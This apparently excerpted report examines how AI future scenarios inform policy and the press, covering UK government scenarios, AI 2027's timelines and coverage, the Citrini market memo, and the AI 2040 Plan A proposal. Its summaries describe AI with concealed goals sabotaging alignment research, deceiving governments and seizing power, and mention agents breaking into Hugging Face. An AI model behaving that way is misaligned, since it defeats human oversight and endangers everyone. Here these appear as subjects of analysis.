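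There was less evidence that scenarios influenced policy. A comparison of four exercises on global environmental change found that people used climate scenarios mostly for further modelling and analysis, although the scenarios also helped frame public debate. A review found that foresight, the wider field of systematic thinking about the future, had limited relevance to practical policy decisions.

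The reviewers suggested several reasons. Governments divide responsibility between departments, have many objectives and often face short-term pressure, and a scenario exercise can't fix these problems. It may also have no clear client. At Shell, Wack knew whose decisions he wanted to change, but a scenario about AI and jobs could concern the finance, education, welfare and technology ministries. Each could leave the response to another.

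Research on companies suggests that managers may reject a scenario if it presents a threat they can't do anything about. Take-Off, the British scenario in which AI with concealed goals controls critical systems, could be rejected for this reason. An official in charge of bus services might reasonably conclude that dealing with it is someone else's job. To make the scenario useful, a workshop organiser would need to ask that official a smaller question, such as how the buses would run if the department had to switch off its AI.

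Officials may also interpret the same set in different ways. In one Dutch planning project, researchers found three contradictory interpretations of the axes along which the scenarios differed, and the team later published documents that used the axes inconsistently. The British scenarios could cause similar confusion because a score of 5 is good when it measures security but bad for workers when it measures labour displacement. Adding a scenario's scores together would therefore produce a meaningless total.

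Governments can make scenarios a routine part of policy work. PBL (2019), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes their use in the Netherlands as relatively well institutionalised and gives examples from national policies on water and nature conservation. Regular use makes it more likely that someone will consult a scenario before a decision, but it does not show that scenarios improve decisions. According to strategy+business, a management magazine, most companies that create scenarios find it difficult to base decisions on them.

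The lack of evidence doesn't prove that scenarios are useless. If a workshop leads a ministry to abandon a bad plan, there may be nothing for a researcher to measure. A fair study would record the plan before and after the workshop and compare the changes with those made by a similar team that did not use scenarios.

### Official use of AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first AI scenarios and that the set is in "regular demand". Its foreword and introduction don't name those departments or describe any policy that changed because of the scenarios. In a more specific example, the health department took high AI capability as given when it adapted the scenarios, narrowing the range before it started work. Global Government Forum's report on the 2026 set repeats the intended uses without giving an example of a department's decision.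 The scenarios' popularity with officials is a reason to evaluate them, but it isn't evidence that they improve policy.

The office has at least said how it wants departments to use the scenarios. It asks officials to consider how they would meet their objectives in each future, decide what to monitor to tell which future is approaching, and test where their plans fail. It also asks them to consider which scenario is best for the UK and how their work could bring it about. In an exercise called backcasting, a team chooses a preferred future for 2030 and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. A publisher that declines to call any scenario desirable therefore leaves that choice to its readers. This makes sense in government, where ministers are supposed to decide which goals to pursue, but it means the set is no longer neutral once a department uses it.

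Central bankers have used AI scenarios in public speeches. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented "hypothetical scenarios for the future" in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a February speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. That May, as a Fed governor, he applied the approach to jobs in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), a speech in Reykjavík.

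Barr returned to the subject in New York on 17 February 2026 with three scenarios. According to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026), AI spreads gradually and avoids mass joblessness in the first, severely damages the job market in the second, and stalls in adoption in the third. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the second a "jobless boom". Each scenario would present a central bank with different problems. In a jobless boom, for example, lower interest rates might increase spending without creating many jobs for the office workers whom AI had replaced.

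Barr went further than the British office by saying which scenario the economy most resembled. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr outlines AI risks to finance, labor market*, he said that it was currently "closest" to the gradual scenario, but that policymakers must also prepare for a destabilised labour market or an AI bust with heavy losses for investors. He cited a study in which 17% of firms used AI. Listeners could easily take his remark as a forecast, although it described only the present, and an economy that looks gradual in February could change quickly by December. The remark was still useful because it gave listeners something to watch. The speeches show how one official thinks about AI, but not whether the Federal Reserve has changed a decision because of these scenarios.

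Tabletop exercises let decision makers respond to a scenario as it unfolds. Players take roles such as a president, a Chinese leader or the head of an AI company, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. The AI Futures Project drew on such exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. They would complement the British scenarios well, because a player could supply the government response that those scenarios leave out. But the results depend on the players and the rules, so if players lose control of AI in six games out of ten, it doesn't mean the real chance is 60%.

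On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo recommended a related method he calls "scenario scrutiny", in which people write out, step by step, how a plan would work and what its consequences would be. He said that many plans fail this scrutiny. He also said that people who expect to "muddle through" should describe what that would look like, and suggested that it might look like *AI 2027*. A reader can use the scenario this way without accepting it as a forecast, but has to explain where their own plan would make events turn out differently.

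### What Vance's reading of AI 2027 shows

J. D. Vance, the American vice president, is the most prominent official known to have read an AI scenario. He discussed AI in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, according to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Axios' *First look* later reported that Vance had read *AI 2027*.

His comments in the interview were more optimistic about work than the scenario is. City Journal quoted him as saying that innovation "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers", despite some disruption. He worried that China might continue developing AI if the United States paused. Some commentators took this to mean that *AI 2027* had failed to persuade him. Others were encouraged that he was willing to discuss a pause at all.

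The interview can't settle that disagreement, because nobody recorded his views before he read the scenario, and he could have worried about China for many other reasons. The scenario also describes both the danger of racing China and the danger of losing to it, so a reader who found every step convincing could come away wanting a treaty or wanting the United States to move faster.

Tracing an effect on policy is harder still. A vice president reads many documents and hears from many advisers, and his administration includes people who disagree with him. *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (The Atlantic, June 2026) found it unclear how Vance's thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce. Vance's reading of the scenario shows that it reached a powerful audience,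 but showing that it influenced policy would require evidence such as a memo that cited it, an official's account of how a decision changed, or a proposal that first appeared after Vance had read it and had no other obvious source.

### A retraining programme in five futures

Suppose a British department wants to offer a one-year course to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The course teaches them to install, supervise and audit AI systems, and each place costs £12,000. The department decides in advance to pay no more than £150,000 for each additional person in work.

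To find that cost, officials have to compare trainees with similar people who don't take the course. If 80 out of 100 would find work anyway and 90 find it after training, the course has helped ten people. A hundred places cost £1.2 million, so each extra person in work costs £120,000.

The displacement scores in the table and the two figures of 50% for people who find work without the course come from the Government Office for Science. The other figures are invented.

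| Scenario | Displacement (1–5) | In work without the course | In work after the course | Cost per extra person in work | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 80% | 90% | £120,000 | Yes |
| Open Frontier | 3 | 80% | 85% | £240,000 | No |
| Augmented Growth | 2 | 80% | 95% | £80,000 | Yes |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 50% | 55% | £240,000 | No |
| Take-Off | 5 | 50% | 52% | £600,000 | No |

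The programme works best in the Augmented Growth scenario, where firms create many jobs integrating and overseeing AI. Even there, it would not help workers who keep their jobs but lose skills by relying on AI, because the course is only for the unemployed.

Slow Burn has fewer of these new jobs, but also fewer displaced workers competing for them. The course stays within the limit, though the department could have trouble filling it. Some firms in this scenario respond to AI by hiring fewer people, so many of those affected are school leavers and graduates who have never had a job. The department would have to change its eligibility rules to reach them.

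In Open Frontier, a department could mistake a failed training course for a success, because 85% of trainees find work afterwards but 80% would have done so without it. Displaced workers in this scenario generally find jobs, but often at much lower pay. The department should therefore measure trainees' earnings as well as their employment, and it might do better to top up their wages for a time.

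In Transformation Economy, the course prepares people for the wrong jobs. New work mostly involves manual skill, physical presence or human contact, while firms let AI run whole office projects with little supervision. Income tax revenue falls as welfare spending rises, so the government may also struggle to pay for the course just as applications increase. The 5-point gain could be an overestimate, because if there are too few jobs, a trainee who gets one may take it from somebody else.

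Take-Off has the same shortage of suitable work, and most people can no longer contribute much through cognitive labour. The economy grows quickly, so the government could perhaps afford to support people, but it would have to raise the money from the owners of capital, who receive a growing share of national income. Retraining people to supervise AI makes little sense here, because human supervisors approve recommendations they barely understand.

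In the stress test, the programme passes in the two scenarios with the least displacement and fails in the three with the most. This makes it a poor choice for ministers who want protection against mass unemployment.

Now suppose the official who writes the business case treats Augmented Growth as the base case, the future the budget assumes, without saying so. The official reports that each extra person in work will cost £80,000, well within the limit, and moves the other four scenarios to an annex on risks. Ministers approve the programme and perhaps double it. A colleague who starts from Transformation Economy reports £240,000 and recommends rejecting the programme. Both have used the same scenarios, course and figures, and neither has said anything false.

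Averaging the scenarios can hide the same choice. If the department gives the five scenarios equal weight and assumes equal enrolment in each, the course helps an average of 7.4 people in every hundred, at about £162,000 per person helped, and narrowly fails. If someone removes Take-Off because it seems too far-fetched, the average rises to 8.75, the cost falls to about £137,000, and the course passes.

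The department could use these results to improve the programme. It could open the course to people who still have jobs, and add training for care or construction, which the office expects some displaced workers to move into. In Transformation Economy, firms still want experienced professionals but have almost stopped hiring beginners, so paid placements could help young people gain experience. If such changes raised the share of people in work in that scenario from 55% to 60%, and a place still cost £12,000, the cost per extra person in work would fall to £120,000, provided some of the jobs would otherwise have stayed vacant.

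The finance ministry will still want one figure for the budget. The department can give it the £80,000 from the Augmented Growth scenario, as long as it names the scenario beside the figure and states on the same page that the original course would have failed in three of the other four scenarios.

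## What happens when a disclaimed scenario reaches the press and the markets?

Officials who test a policy against a scenario set have the full document in front of them, including its notices and footnotes. Most other people first hear of a scenario through a headline, a podcast or a fall in share prices. *AI 2027* reached more people than its authors had expected, and many of them learned a date by which the authors gave AGI no more than an even chance of arriving. In February 2026, an essay whose opening described it as "a scenario, not a prediction" reached Wall Street, and journalists partly blamed it for a fall in the market.

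### The year in the title

The AI Futures Project began its first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. The team kept the original dates because moving a nearly finished story back a year would have taken a lot of work, and Kokotajlo thought it would hardly change the implications. Most of the authors still thought that 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year.

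In the first footnote on the AI 2027 site, the authors wrote that they disagreed somewhat about dates, that their median was "somewhat longer" than the scenario depicted, and that the story showed "something like our mode". A discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reproduces the wording. The footnote gave no years for the medians, and the only date in the scenario's title was 2027.

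Much depends on which of these figures a reader has in mind. Suppose a forecaster estimates when AGI will arrive, then revises the estimate a year later.

| Year of arrival | First forecast | Forecast a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | – |
| 2026 | 15% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 12% |
| 2028 | 15% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 13% |
| 2030 | 8% | 10% |
| Later or never | 27%, thinly spread | 42%, thinly spread |

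In the first forecast, the most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2027 (the mode), but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028 (the median). The mode is earlier because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, and those late possibilities push the median later without making any single late year likely.

In the second forecast, the forecaster moved the mode from 2027 to 2028 and the median from 2028 to 2030. A reporter who compared the old mode with the new median would announce a three-year delay. The same comparison would show a one-year delay even if the forecaster had changed nothing.

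A box in the scenario, placed at the end of 2026, made the mistake easier. It says that over the course of 2027 the AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. *AI 2027* calls this "roughly our median guess" and says it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. The guess was apparently about the speed of the change once it had begun. A reader who had skipped the footnote could easily conclude that 2027 was the median year for superhuman AI.

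Kokotajlo spoke openly about his later date. He told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that his guess was now more like 2028, and he explained the difference between mode and median to Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the same newspaper. He later wrote that he hadn't expected people to make so much of it.

### The dispute over the name

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted on X that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario, and that his own estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". People who knew only the title could take this as a retreat from 2027. On 22 November the team added a note to the front page of *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that nobody knew exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Like the footnote,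 the note didn't give the medians, but it linked to the latest forecasts.

Some readers wanted a new title. One suggested "If AI was 2027", arguing that many people would remember only the title, and that sceptics would treat any later date as an attempt to make the prediction fit the evidence. Kokotajlo shared the worry, but thought that renaming the scenario had serious drawbacks as a way to publicise something the team had said from the beginning, though he conceded that they might have to do it anyway. He preferred to publish more scenarios, including an "AI 2032" based on Lifland's median at the time, so that people would not associate the project with a single year.

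Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was harsher. He thought the title drew short-term attention but would damage credibility once 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked another name if he had objected before the launch. The team had chosen the title after an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", modelled on the title of a scenario he had written in 2021, and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". His third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", was the only one that left out the year, and in hindsight the only one he thought would have been better.

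Defenders of the title "AI 2027" pointed out that a vaguer one might have attracted fewer readers. One also argued that the year would hardly matter. If AI is obviously transforming the world by late 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped. But the year could matter if AI advances enormously by the end of 2027 without surpassing humans at everything, because a critic could then use the title to dismiss a warning that was mostly right.

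Others objected to the date itself, not just its use in the title. One lead author's median was 2028 and another's was 2031, so they asked why the story wasn't set in 2029 or 2030. Lifland answered that a scenario may reasonably depict the most likely year if that year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The invented forecaster's 2027 meets the first condition because it covers the 20th to the 40th percentile. Lifland added that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise, but accepted that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between their medians.

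His second condition, openness, is harder to meet. The authors were open in a footnote, but far more people saw the title. In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland said that the name was part of why people focused on dates more than the team had expected. He still thought the overall effect was good because many people had come to believe that AI could arrive soon, which was what the authors wanted to convey. He was more disappointed that few people had built on the scenario by writing good alternatives. The team had written two endings partly because it worried that a single ending would make people overestimate its confidence.

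### How a new forecast became a delayed doomsday

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, and within weeks several newspapers reported that AI doomsday had been delayed. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story said in its first sentence that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and mentioned further down that the new forecast contained no date for the destruction of humanity.

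The same article included most of the information a careful reader needed. It reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, and it described human extinction as one possible ending. Near the end, it quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". But the headline and opening were about a date for extinction that he had not revised, and many people read no further.

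Other outlets reported the scenario less accurately. The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie wrote in *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) that the scenario had "predicted" the destruction of humanity. Its subheading said the "doomer scenario" had moved back to 2030, but the ending in which AI kills most people had always been set in that year. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "doomsayer" who was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end.

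The business magazine Inc made the largest error, in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). According to a copy on a blog, the article opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI research is still speeding up that month and superintelligence is months away. The article turned a guess about when AI would surpass people into a date for human extinction, and left out the ending in which humanity survives.

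The AI Futures Project responded in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which names stories in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and also criticises the Washington Post. Some stories had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Others had compared the old mode with a new median or with a figure from the new model. Several had attributed to Kokotajlo a result that the model produced with Lifland's assumptions.

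The next table compares estimates of the same kind. AGI here means AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks. The modes are approximate, as Lifland described them, and he gave the later one in the AXRP interview.

| Figure | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
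| The authors' most likely year for AGI | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | about 1 year |
| Superintelligence, as a newspaper reader would compare it | 2027, in the story | 2034, from the model | 7 years |

The reporters were therefore right that the forecasts had moved later, and the change in the medians was news. Their main mistake was about the size of the change. Kokotajlo also had not given up on the original date. Lifland said in the interview that Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%.

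The figure of 2034 was also misleading as a median, because the model's website showed the result of a single run in which every uncertain quantity had its median value. Such a run can finish much earlier or later than the median of many runs in which the quantities vary. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years, independently of the other. The median for each stage is two years, so the single run takes four. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven, because at least one stage takes six years in five of the nine cases.

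Lifland's median dates for an AI that automates coding and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median estimate of the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. A journalist could quote any of these numbers accurately and still mislead readers about the others.

The authors accepted part of the blame. They wrote that comparing the old mode with the new median was wrong, but also "tricky", because they had not displayed the old medians or the new mode prominently. An explanation at the top left of the site labelled the default result as Lifland's, but journalists still attributed it to Kokotajlo, so the team changed the default to his assumptions.

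The correction had little effect on the newspapers. In a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors said they had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one answered, and it denied any error in its article. Another commenter advised them to contact the reporters and their editors directly.

The press coverage also left out the earlier history of the forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by December 2022 it had fallen to 2027. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Over the whole period, both men moved their dates earlier by much more than they moved them later, but someone who heard only about the January 2026 change might think they always postpone the date when it gets close.

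### The charts behind the date

Some readers trusted the date because it came with several research supplements and simulation code. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the part that forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder". titotal recognised that none of the authors had 2027 as their median, but objected that the modelling did not justify the confidence it gave readers in 2027 as a plausible year.

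The most striking problem concerned the length of tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person. One version of the model started with tasks of 15 minutes and assumed that this length would first double in 4.5 months. Each further doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

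The curve reaches infinity in less than four years, whatever length of task it starts from. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. Titotal also criticised the authors for treating the 10% as certain, since it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

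A curve that reaches an infinite value can still be useful. Engineers often use an approximation only over the range where it works, and the model did switch to another method once AI reached a set level. But this approach requires good evidence that the curve is right within that range, and Titotal thought the evidence given was weak. For example, a recent speed-up fits many curves that grow faster than an exponential, and it could also be temporary.

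Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and changed the model, including its treatment of the 10%. The authors maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. At first they thought the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but they later added that it might. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. On AXRP he credited titotal and an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, with finding real problems, but he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general.

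The team also gave a more basic reply, that the date in the story did not come from the finished model. Kokotajlo recalled that they had set AGI in 2027 based on his median at the time. That median rested on arguments about training AI to carry out longer tasks and on a crude early version of the later modelling. The team worked on the story and supplements in parallel, and used the finished timelines model mostly as a sanity check. An error in the code therefore does not refute the story. But the charts were also weaker support for the date than many readers probably assumed, since readers who see a story beside a simulation will naturally think the simulation produced it.

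Checking the scenario against events raises the problem of mode and median again. By November 2025 Kokotajlo had concluded that the world was moving somewhat more slowly than the story, which is different from saying that it was moving more slowly than he had expected. In the story, AI surpasses all humans about 32 months after publication. If AGI arrived in mid-2028, in line with Kokotajlo's median, the world would have moved at roughly four-fifths of the story's average speed. If it arrived in mid-2031, in line with Lifland's, the speed would have been less than half. Finding that events are running at half the pace of *AI 2027* would therefore show that the story was too fast, but not that Lifland's forecast was.

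Even sympathetic graders can misread how the scenario relates to its authors' forecasts. One person evaluating the scenario complained that the authors had repeatedly described it as faster than their mode. An author pointed out that they had said median, not mode.

### An imaginary memo from 2028

Citrini Research, an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday, 22 February 2026. The firm wrote it with Alap Shah as a memo looking back from June 2028. Unlike the AI 2027 team, they did not offer their story as a best guess. They also put their disclaimer in a better place, at the beginning, where readers would see it before any of the numbers.

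By June 2028 in the story, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2%. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, an article in Fortune, the crisis develops as a loop:

1. AI agents become good enough to replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers.
2. Companies dismiss these workers to raise their profit margins, then spend the savings on more AI.
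3. The additional AI leads to more layoffs, and people who used to earn high salaries stop spending.
4. Borrowers who once looked safe default on their share of a $13 trillion mortgage market.
5. Businesses use AI to write their own software and cancel subscriptions, so software companies owned by private equity firms default on billions of dollars of debt.

The essay calls the resulting output "Ghost GDP". The economy produces more, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and never reaches ordinary consumers.

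Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight within days. Flight began with the labour market, where job postings for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before. A survey also found that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". This is reasonable evidence that the collapse had not started, but it doesn't rule out a collapse by 2028, when the memo is set.

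His argument about speed is stronger because it applies to any year. An AI's ability to help improve itself does not make companies adopt it faster. New technologies have usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. Replacing most office work would also take far more computing power than firms now use. If demand made that computing power more expensive than a worker for some task, companies would keep the worker.

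Flight argued that money saved on wages stays in the economy. Firms that produce more cheaply can lower their prices, which makes customers better off, and owners can spend or reinvest their profits. He concluded that the crisis could happen only if labour income collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing, which goes too far. In an invented example, companies cut wages by $100 billion, and the dismissed workers had been spending $90 billion of that. If owners and AI suppliers spend $50 billion of the money and invest another $30 billion, total demand falls by $10 billion. This is a much smaller shock than losing the full $90 billion, but it could still cause further layoffs if governments and central banks did nothing.

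Both sides have some historical support. Flight cited John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would produce a 15-hour working week. Productivity did rise, but people found new things to buy and kept working. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, told the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong that a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. The example shows that workers can wait decades for a share of the gains, though stagnant wages are very different from 10% unemployment.

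Flight also mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of work "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario on Substack. This was unfair, because the scenario was published with a statement that it was not a prediction. But most of his other objections still apply. A scenario has to be plausible, and a critic can challenge its economic mechanism whether or not its authors expect that mechanism to operate.

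Press coverage preserved the disclaimer better than it had the footnote in AI 2027, but only partly. Lichtenberg introduced the essay as highly speculative "financial fiction" about a hypothetical future, but a few sentences later he wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". Anyone who quoted that sentence alone would be quoting a forecast. Citrini's reputation may have encouraged this reading. The firm had built the most popular finance newsletter on Substack after spotting good investments in AI and weight-loss drugs, and its readers were used to looking for trades in what it published.

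### Did the essay move the market?

Stocks fell that week. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Lichtenberg was less cautious and wrote that the memo had "spooked markets". The memo appeared on Sunday and prices fell when trading resumed, which suggests a link, but traders also had news about tariffs and AI products to consider. Any of these could have lowered the same companies' share prices.

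Economists would normally use an event study, which estimates how much a share would have moved without the event. If a hypothetical software company mentioned in the essay usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, they would expect its shares to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If the shares actually fall 6%, the abnormal return is −4.8 points. They could then compare this with similar software companies that the essay did not mention. If those had an average abnormal return of −3.5 points, the extra fall associated with being in the essay would be 1.3 points.

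Even those 1.3 points might not be due to the essay. It presumably named companies that seemed especially vulnerable to AI, and the same companies would suffer most from an impressive new AI product. The comparison could also miss part of the effect, because a frightening story about software may lead investors to sell shares in all software companies, including those it does not name. When news breaks during trading hours, researchers can look at prices minute by minute. The effect of an essay published on a Sunday is harder to isolate, because Monday's opening prices also reflect everything else that happened over the weekend.

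The safest conclusion is that the essay attracted a lot of attention from investors and plausibly contributed to the fall, but the coverage in Bloomberg Law and Fortune doesn't establish how much it contributed. Testimony from traders who sold because of the essay would help establish that, as would evidence that share prices of the companies in it fell most when it was spreading fastest, and not when other news arrived.

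If the essay did contribute, investors may have sold without mistaking it for a prediction. A share price reflects unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones. Suppose the essay raised investors' estimate of the probability of a 38% crash from 2% to 4%. With everything else unchanged, stocks should then fall by almost 0.8% (2 percentage points of added probability times a 38% loss). An investor could agree with the authors that the crisis would probably not happen and still sell because they thought the essay described a neglected risk.

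Other investors could sell without changing their view of AI. A trader who regards the essay as pure fiction may expect nervous readers to sell on Monday morning, and will want to sell before them. The authors' opinion of their own scenario doesn't matter to that trader. The disclaimer would prevent the sale only if it convinced other investors and the trader believed that it had.

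## Can the same authors predict and recommend?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a frightening forecast, in April 2025 and *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for avoiding that outcome, in July 2026. It presented the first as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and the second as a recommendation, so readers can tell which document is meant to predict and which to recommend. They still have to decide whether people who want governments to slow AI down can forecast impartially what will happen without a slowdown.

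### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The endings branch from a vote in late 2027. OpenBrain, the story's leading American company, has AI that does its own research. China has stolen an earlier model and is only a few months behind. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to continue.

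In the race ending, as Lifland summarised it on AXRP, they continue. The AI builds successors that share its goals, and each country gives its AI more control for fear of falling behind the other. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace deal that looks good to both governments but serves only the AIs. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon.

In the slowdown ending, the company pauses briefly and switches to a safer way of building AI. Its short lead over China leaves too little time to test the new method properly, but the method works. The US and China make a similar deal, this time with an American AI that does what people intend. A very small group may still end up with enormous power.

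The team finished the race ending first and then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Lifland said they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident, and they also wanted to work out what success would require. They spent some time trying to write an ending in which humanity had more than a few months to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the geopolitics believable. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether the good ending therefore needed more luck than humanity should expect, Lifland agreed.

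Relying on luck is not necessarily a fault in a forecast, especially when the forecasters think the unlucky ending is more likely. It would be a serious fault in advice, because a reader who took the slowdown ending as a recommendation would conclude that a few months' delay is enough, which the team evidently doesn't believe. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide on a Japanese consultancy's website, reports that one alternative to Plan A leads into the slowdown ending, and that the team calls this alternative "still a bad plan". That supports the disclaimer on *AI 2027*, since the team did not want governments to aim for this hopeful ending.

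In 2025 they called that ending more hopeful, but on Plan A's front page, the AI Futures Project writes that *AI 2027* predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Both descriptions fit the story, but the later one doesn't mention that humans keep control of AI in one of the endings, and it makes the case for a new plan look stronger.

### What Plan A proposes

In Plan A, the United States proposes a deal to China in 2029, a year before AI companies would otherwise have fully automated their research. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on inspection. Owners of large data centres and makers of AI chips declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies pause all training of new models but can keep running the models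 they have. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

From 2030 the deal follows four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

- Buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself.
- Publish almost all AI research, while keeping customers' conversations private.
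- Let companies in many countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- Keep the progress reversible in case the deal collapses.

The last principle addresses a danger the plan itself creates. If the deal held for several years and then broke down, the race would restart with far more computing power. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much, ten times faster. At ten times the speed, a step that would have taken a year before the deal would take about five weeks. The plan therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its data centres in Canada and the United States would build in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

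Development pauses again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. Huge numbers of these AI systems then work on alignment, under guard, and countries cautiously resume work towards superintelligence in 2040. The economy also changes quickly. It grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Most people live on a "citizen's dividend" that governments fund with fees on computing power and robots.

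### Plans B, C, D and S

The team contrasts Plan A with other ways the United States could respond. In a supplement, Lifland estimated how each response would turn out if the government attempted it starting in early 2029, and five of the six authors gave odds that it would happen. Hamamoto reports these figures. "Takeover" means that AI with goals nobody intended seizes control.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of happening |
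|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | Makes the deal with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: Fight China | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the longer lead for safety work | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | Slows its own companies by law, without sabotage | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: Burn the lead | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
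| D: Race | Goes at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: Shut it all down | Halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | Included in "other" |

Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D. The low odds of adoption don't undermine the recommendation, because on his figures each percentage point of probability that shifts from Plan D to Plan A adds almost half a point to the chance of avoiding a takeover.

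Other published figures differ. Rodriguez and Cox give a 5–20% chance for Plan A "or something like it", which may be higher because it includes similar deals. They also report Kokotajlo's estimate that even Plan A carries about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, whereas Lifland's figures imply a 28% risk of takeover. Kokotajlo and Lifland may have been estimating slightly different things, but the plan they recommend is extremely dangerous on either estimate. Kokotajlo compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thought every alternative was worse.

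Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo had revised his odds. The Lawfare host said Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. A petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, signed by about 1,000 AI company employees, had also encouraged him. Plan D lost ten points and Plan A gained only three, so his hopes for restraint in general had risen more than his hopes for his own plan.

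### Which parts are forecast and which are wished for

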